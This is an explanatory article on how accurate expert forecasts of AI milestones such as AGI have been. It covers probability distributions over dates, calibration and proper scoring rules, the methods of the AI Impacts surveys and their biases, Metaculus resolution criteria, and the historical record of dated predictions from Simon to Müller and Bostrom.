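# How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been, and how to state their uncertainty to a public that wants a date

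## What an AI forecast says and how it is scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters disagree about where the threshold lies. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these forecasts, and journalists usually report them as a single year.

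Past AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Many forecasts of general machine intelligence, and of AI's effects on work, named dates that passed without the predicted change. AI systems have often improved on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, faster than forecast. Judging these errors takes care, because a serious forecast spreads probability over many dates and the year in the headline only summarizes it.

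### Where the forecasts come from

Survey organisers ask many AI researchers the same questions at one time; AI Impacts has run the best-known series. Members of a standing panel, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answer repeatedly, so readers can see how opinion changes. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect probabilities or bets from many volunteers and pool them. Trend modellers extend a measured quantity, such as the computing power used in training, to the point where they expect the milestone. Company leaders give dates in essays, interviews and speeches.

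Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, while superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) know forecasting but not AI. They find no empirical basis for deciding which group's opinion should weigh more. Language models largely drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the human authors checked it.

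Forecasts also differ in what they claim. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which gives an earliest date but no latest date or probability. Some forecasts depend on a condition that is easy to leave out when repeating them. The dates in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters combine three ways of anchoring a trend model, and each author chooses the weights.

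### A spread of probabilities over dates

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster considers when some AI milestone will arrive. Her whole belief might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance that it arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 9% | 31% |
| 2031 | 7% | 38% |
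| 2032 | 6% | 44% |
| 2033 | 5% | 49% |
| 2034 | 4% | 53% |
| 2035 | 4% | 57% |
| 2036–2040 | 13% | 70% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 82% |
| 2051–2075 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2075, or never | 10% | |

The forecaster's most likely year for arrival, the mode, is 2029. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2034. Her 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 2028 to 2075. A newspaper could print any of these figures and accurately report the same belief.

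These summaries lie far apart because the distribution is lopsided: the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. The mode is the riskiest summary to quote alone. The forecaster gives 2029 only 10% and gives 78% to a later date or never, so she expects 2029 to end without the milestone having been reached. The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared, and the most likely decade is the 2030s. No average date can be calculated, because some of the probability may be on "never".

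The summaries also change even when the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. Suppose 2029 ends without the milestone and she has learned nothing else. She removes the 22% she had put on the first three years and scales up the rest to total 100%. Her mode is now 2030 and her median is about 2037 (if the probability for 2036–2040 is evenly spread). She has only applied her original belief, but to an outsider she appears to be backing away from a failed prediction.

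Some newspapers have already confused the mode of an AI forecast with its median. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems come to automate AI research. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its dates matched the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. By publication his median was later, but the team still saw the scenario's date as close to the mode, or most likely year. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later released a new model, and several newspapers compared the old mode with that model's output using median parameters. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. The group's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, calls these comparisons wrong but concedes that the authors had not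 reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently. Sarma and colleagues may make the same mistake when they write that Kokotajlo shifted from about 2027 to about 2030.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur. If she forecasts dates, about 80% of milestones should arrive within her 80% intervals and about half before her median dates. Sharpness is how narrow her intervals are, or how close her probabilities are to 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

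In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Sharp forecasts that are poorly calibrated are worse, because people act on them. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

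A record can also look calibrated when it isn't. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters 10,000 times and checked where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution. With good forecasts, outcomes land equally often in every tenth of the distribution. All four forecasters passed this test or came very close, though only one was ideal. One of the others gave each task at random to one of three students. The first student aimed too high, the second aimed too low and the third spread his forecasts too wide, but their errors cancelled out in the combined record. Pooling AI questions on which experts were too slow with questions on which they were too fast could hide errors in much the same way, which is a good reason to keep the two kinds apart.

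### Scoring two forecasters

A score turns calibration and sharpness into one number. For a yes/no question, let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two usual scores are:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and a forecaster's score is the average over many questions. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Metaculus leaves off the minus sign, so higher is better there. Older Brier scores must be halved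 to compare them with modern ones, because Brier added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which gives a scale from 0 to 2.

Here are two invented forecasters, one bold and one cautious, on five invented questions.

| Question | Outcome | Bold | Brier | Log | Cautious | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 90% on a named maths test by December | Yes | 97% | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
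| A named company releases its next model by June | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| A named parliament passes an AI licensing law this year | No | 4% | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 35% | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| An AI system wins a named coding contest | Yes | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.11 | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Driverless taxis open to the public in a named city by December | No | 97% | 0.9409 | 3.51 | 65% | 0.4225 | 1.05 |
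| **Average** | | | **0.191** | **0.75** | | **0.198** | **0.59** |

The bold forecaster wins narrowly on the Brier score but loses clearly on the logarithmic score, where she does worse than the person who says 50% to everything. The taxi question makes the difference because a Brier penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the truth approaches zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that going from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by a further 2.3 if she is wrong.

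The logarithmic score has a plain reading too. If the events are independent, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, adding up the scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The bold forecaster gave a probability of 2.4% to the exact set of five results that occurred, and the cautious one gave it 5.3%. (With correlated questions, which are common in AI, the multiplication no longer holds.)

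More questions would not necessarily settle which of the two forecasters is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that sound scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever compares them has to choose a score that suits the use. If a confident but wrong forecast would be disastrous, the logarithmic score is the more natural choice.

### Why honest probabilities score best

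Forecasts are scored with squares or logarithms because a simpler score, the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. The probability of a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average, but she would score 0.80 by saying 5%. Similarly, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%.

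Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by stating what she believes, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let her believe *q* and say *p*. The penalty she expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

She has no control over the last term. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast gives her the lowest expected penalty. Brier averages are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because the last term is largest for a toss-up and close to zero for a nearly certain outcome. Someone who answers only easy questions will therefore look skilled.

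The logarithmic score is strictly proper as well. Metaculus gives an example in its own points, a rescaled logarithmic score in which higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to gain 28 points if she says 80%, 24 if she says 70%, and 21 if she says 90%, and to lose 34 if she says 99%.

Counting forecasts as simply right or wrong, as news stories tend to, is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this count depends only on which side of 50% the forecast fell, so 51% and 99% earn the same credit. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He had met forecasters who were "playing the system", and he designed his score so that they would gain nothing by it.

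### What a single outcome can show

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on average, not in every case. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is not proved wrong if it doesn't happen, since she said that would happen three times in ten. Even ten such forecasts are too few to show much about her calibration. If the true chance is 70% each time and the events are independent, anywhere from five to nine of them could easily happen. With a hundred forecasts, the number that happen should usually fall between about 61 and 79. It takes about that many to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one who says 70% for events that happen only 55% of the time.

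Which of the two invented forecasters looks more skilled also depends on one event in one city. If the taxis had opened on time, the bold forecaster would have beaten the cautious one on the Brier score, averaging 0.003 against 0.138, and on the logarithmic score too.

When two people give an event different probabilities, the outcome is evidence for one forecast over the other. Suppose one said 70% and the other 99%, and the event doesn't happen. The first gave that result a 30% chance and the second 1%, so it favours the first forecast by thirty to one. A single miss can therefore count heavily against a confident forecast.

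Scoring questions before their deadline can also bias the results. "Will AI do this before 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before then, but as no only when 2030 comes. A tally of settled questions like this in 2028 will therefore include only those that resolved as yes, and a forecaster who always says yes will look very accurate. Metaculus guards against this by averaging each score over the question's full planned duration, even when the answer comes early.

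AGI is the hardest case because it can arrive only once. No forecast of it has yet come true under a definition that the field agrees on, so nobody has a record of getting the date right. Sarma and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on every method in use. Forecasters can be tested only indirectly, on nearer-term questions such as what next year's benchmark scores will be. Sarma and colleagues caution, however, that someone who is well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones.

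The other evidence comes from deadlines that have passed. A distribution over dates contains a yes/no forecast for every date, and each can be scored once its date passes. If the milestone in the invented table has not arrived by the end of 2029, the forecaster's 22% for that deadline receives a Brier penalty of 0.05, and a rival's 90% would receive 0.81. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a score that adds up such penalties over all dates, the continuous ranked probability score, but nobody can calculate it until the arrival date is known. Until then, passed deadlines can only show that a forecast was too early. They can count against a forecaster who expected AGI by 2020, but not against one who expects it in 2090, even if 2090 turns out to be decades too late.

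## How survey questions shape the date experts give

Few people have a full distribution in mind like the one in the invented table, so survey organisers ask for a few points on it. They then draw a curve through each person's points, average the curves and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. The choices made at each step can change the date, and the wording of the question can change it by decades.

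AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly identical questions, so its results show these effects well. It asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

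| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, the date AI Impacts first published before small changes to its code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. The dates in the last row come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, which reported them when AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered it.

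### Who answers

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses. Of these, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The 2022 survey went to half the authors at only two of the conferences, and 738 people (17%) responded.

Response rates this low are common for long mailing lists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that would predict a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. They sent at least four reminders and offered each respondent $50, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part.

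A low response rate biases the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who earned their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods concludes that a perfectly representative sample would probably have given an earlier date.

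The 2024 survey had a lower response rate of 10%, with 2,052 responses from 19,874 addresses. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to build the mailing list. The survey may miss many of the people who know most about the newest systems, though nobody has shown that they forecast better.

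Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that enthusiasts and worriers didn't dominate the survey, which seems fair. It also means that the 2047 date rests mostly on quick judgements by people who had not studied the question. The organisers estimated that respondents took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, which covered many other topics.

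### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two ways of asking about dates. Half see fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half see fixed years and give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled belief would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

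In practice the two groups describe very different curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the answers to the 2023 survey before any curve-fitting.

| Question about HLMI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
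| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. After the organisers fitted and averaged the curves, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

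The fixed-years question also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) said they didn't know which question gives more accurate answers, and they weighted both equally.

The 2023 survey also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. If someone had worked in an area for ten years and thought it had covered 40% of the distance in that time, the rest would take 15 more years at the same speed. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI questions. The method assumes a constant rate of progress, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

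Despite these effects, the survey is good evidence that researchers' expectations moved earlier, though it is much weaker evidence that they expected 2047 itself. AI Impacts asked both forms of the question each time, so switching between them can't explain the change from 2060 to 2047. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. The longer mailing list didn't cause the change either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

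### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three points, so the organisers fit a gamma distribution to get a probability for every year. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set the curve's shape and how far it stretches. If a researcher gives the median answers above, 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve can reach 10%, 50% and 90% at about 5, 20 and 53 years.

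Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who put a 90% chance on the event happening within 150 years, where the fitted curve puts 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Gamma curves also cannot represent "never", because they all eventually approach 100%. In the 2023 survey, the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years.

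Adamczewski refitted each expert's answers with a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. The combined result hardly changed, although some of the original individual curves had been badly wrong.

Next, the organisers average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to arrival by year $t$, and there are $n$ respondents, the combined curve is

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

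The headline date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few answers of "never" would outweigh all the others. Among respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

Averaging probabilities can still misrepresent what most respondents think. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 2%, 10%, 40%, 98% and 100%. The mean is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, though three of the five gave HLMI less than even odds of arriving by then. The median is 40%, so a headline based on the median would give a later date.

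In the real data, using the median moves the dates for low probabilities later and the dates for high probabilities earlier, while the 50% dates stay about the same. The combined forecast therefore looks more confident. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience but says he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

His most consequential change was to treat high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour as two wordings of one question and combine the answers, giving each wording equal weight.

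| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table lists 2110 where AI Impacts published 2116. Changing the averaging method barely moves the 50% dates, so nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 must come from including the answers about occupations.

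One objection to 2073 is that it averages over a disagreement nobody understands. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already does this when it merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which lie 17 years apart. Without combining the different wordings, one would have to report four dates, and readers would remember whichever one they liked. His argument is a good reason not to treat 2047 as the natural answer, but it doesn't make 2073 a better forecast. He has only moderate confidence in this change.

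A single curve also hides how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities anywhere from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. The narrow band around the average curve in AI Impacts' own charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. It would shrink if more people responded, even if they disagreed just as widely, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

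### Two descriptions of nearly the same thing

In every survey, the date for full automation of labour has been more than fifty years after the date for HLMI. This is the strangest result in these surveys. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too, and a consistent forecaster would not put the second milestone long after the first. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering them.

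Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. One possibility is the questions that came before each milestone. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science and healthcare. Respondents asked about HLMI did not get these questions. Thinking about the hardest cases may lead people to give later dates, and AI Impacts could test this by dropping the occupation questions for half of the respondents asked about full automation.

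The HLMI question also tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the question about occupations does not. Some respondents may therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters in their answers about occupations. That could explain part of the gap, but it would account for all 69 years in the 2023 survey only if respondents expected very serious disruption.

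Respondents may also picture different things when they read the questions. Grace and colleagues tested the questions and suggest that "occupation" might bring physical work to mind in a way that "task" does not. Respondents might also date the point at which employers replace their workers, although the definition rules this out. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their published review, where they write that the full-automation estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, so respondents in a hurry could probably make it too.

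The shape of the combined curve makes the gap look larger in years than it is in probability. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents who gave full automation of labour almost no chance and another who thought it almost certain. The average of the two groups rises slowly, gaining only 30 percentage points between 2051 and 2110. At about half a point a year, a five-point change in the average moves the date by about ten years. This probably helps explain why the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the HLMI date moved only 13.

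None of these explanations rules out the others, and no experiment has yet separated them. Until one does, it is misleading to quote either date without the other. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the result for HLMI, one gave the results for both HLMI and full automation of labour, and the other 13 gave neither. VentureBeat reported a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and then a 10% chance of all occupations becoming automatable by 2037. A reader who missed the difference in probabilities could conclude that researchers expect full automation first.

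### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, answers questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their forecasts with the general public's. Here too, the forecasts depend on who answers. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

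In 2025 LEAP asked its members about scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slow to rapid progress. Because "rapid progress" is too vague to check directly, LEAP asked them to forecast what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They forecast that 23% would choose rapid progress.

The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected the description after criticism. The mistake is easy to make because both quantities are percentages and both add up to 100% across the scenarios. But a panellist who forecasts a vote has to consider two things: what AI will be like, and how far the panel will agree about it. Let *P* be her probability that progress really is rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel that she thinks would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it isn't. The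 share she should forecast is

$$s = P \times a + (1 - P) \times b$$

This is certain to equal *P* only if the panel would be unanimous, so that *a* is 100% and *b* is zero. With less agreement, very different beliefs lead to the same answer, as three invented panellists show.

| | Her probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Share she forecasts |
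|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| Beth | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Carla | 38% | 60% | 0% | 23% |

Anna is sure that progress won't be rapid but expects almost a quarter of her colleagues to think afterwards that it was. Carla gives rapid progress a 38% chance and expects many colleagues to deny it even if it happens. The published figure doesn't show which of these beliefs an expert holds, so a simple correction can't recover the probability of rapid progress from it. The Institute would have had to ask for that probability separately.

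The original question was reasonable, because a vote gives a vague scenario a definite result and so lets the Institute eventually score the forecasts. But it also means the panellists have to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology.

### What would count as a "yes"

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by rules fixed in advance, whether the event has happened. The AI Impacts questions have no such rules, and nobody could test a machine on every task that people do. Forecasting platforms need rules to score their users, so they replace the broad idea of AGI with a list of tests. Their users then forecast the date when a machine will pass those tests.

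A well-known Metaculus question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system must meet all of these conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it exchange text, images and audio with it and with people.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average.
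- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, on its first attempt.
- It can control suitable robotic equipment well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.

The exam and programming clauses concern work done on a computer. The car clause also requires dexterity and is the most likely to delay a "yes". An AI system could do the work of lawyers, programmers and scientists and still fail because it can't guide a robot's hands to fit small parts together. A forecaster who expects such a system in 2030 but thinks robots will need five more years should answer 2035.

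The Turing test could also cause a delay, since companies may have little reason to build a system that passes as human for two hours. Metaculus accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers in place of a demonstration, so the question can resolve even if nobody arranges the tests. But the system must be capable of passing them, and its developers must be willing to say so in public. If a company had such a system in 2031 and kept it secret until 2033, the question would stay open until then.

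## Predictions of human-level AI made decades ahead

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for almost seventy years, so many of their dates have passed. The early forecasters rarely gave probabilities and never set rules for deciding whether they had been right. Their record is still the longest available, and sceptics usually cite it when somebody names a new date.

### The first dated predictions

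On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell. The published text, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
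- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

Simon also predicted that machines would handle every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to, but he gave no date more specific than a "visible future".

The chess prediction is the easiest to check. No computer was champion in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the wait was forty years instead of ten (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The predictions about theorems and music are harder to judge because Simon did not define "important" or "considerable". A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint when he spoke, and he had heard from "a competent judge" that the results were interesting.

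Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do. Writers usually quote it from a 1965 book, which gives a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also found that Simon qualified it in the next sentences, where he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Simon was therefore predicting less than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because he didn't expect machines to be cheaper than people at everything. Even this weaker prediction failed. The commercial successes of the mid-1980s were expert systems, programs that each imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, such as configuring computer orders.

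In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and nobody had solved the problem by then. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), Minsky was already calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closest to a modern forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. This estimate was conditional on its happening within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin designing better machines. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The milestones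 differ a little, but his central date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and even his last range ended in 2004.

A famous prediction attributed to Minsky probably doesn't belong in the record. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot exploring the moon, though a later historian wrote that the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

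These men were also more optimistic than their colleagues. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about three in five respondents were too early and the rest may still be right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

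### A collection of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger sample, a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the future of AI, by searching the literature.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance to a particular year, he used that year, and if the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint. He counted each survey as one prediction and used the median respondent's date. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

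The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years away, as in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those in past failed predictions.

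They also tested a popular joke, that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so the joke has little support. They counted only dates close to the expected death, so the result doesn't show how many of the predictors expected to live to see AI.

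The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping them by the predictor's field.

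| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers resemble futurists, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. Armstrong still sees a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but the preference is modest among ordinary AI researchers, and he calls the data "incredibly sparse".

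The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failures, so the list was bound to consist mostly of predictions that put human-level AI a short time ahead, whether or not such predictions show poor judgement.

The data have other limits. Many of the predictions were remarks in essays or interviews, and Armstrong had to decide whether a phrase such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. Few people gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate calibration from these dates. Open Philanthropy found that many old long-range forecasts on other subjects were also too vague to score.

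The collection is also lopsided. In a later version with 65 predictions by individuals, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, so there is almost no data from those two decades to test the popular claim that AI has always been twenty years away. AI Impacts suggests two reasons why such collections lean towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

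### A survey with probabilities

Müller and Bostrom avoided some of these problems by asking everyone for probabilities on the same question. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), they surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom called this high-level machine intelligence, but AI Impacts sets a higher bar for the same term by including every task.

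| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| **All (medians)** | **170 of 549** | **2022** | **2040** | **2075** |

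All of the 10% dates have passed, the last of them in 2024, and no machine could do most human professions by then. This is very weak evidence against the survey, since the Brier penalty for a 10% forecast that doesn't come true is only 0.01. The survey's central claim can't be checked until 2040.

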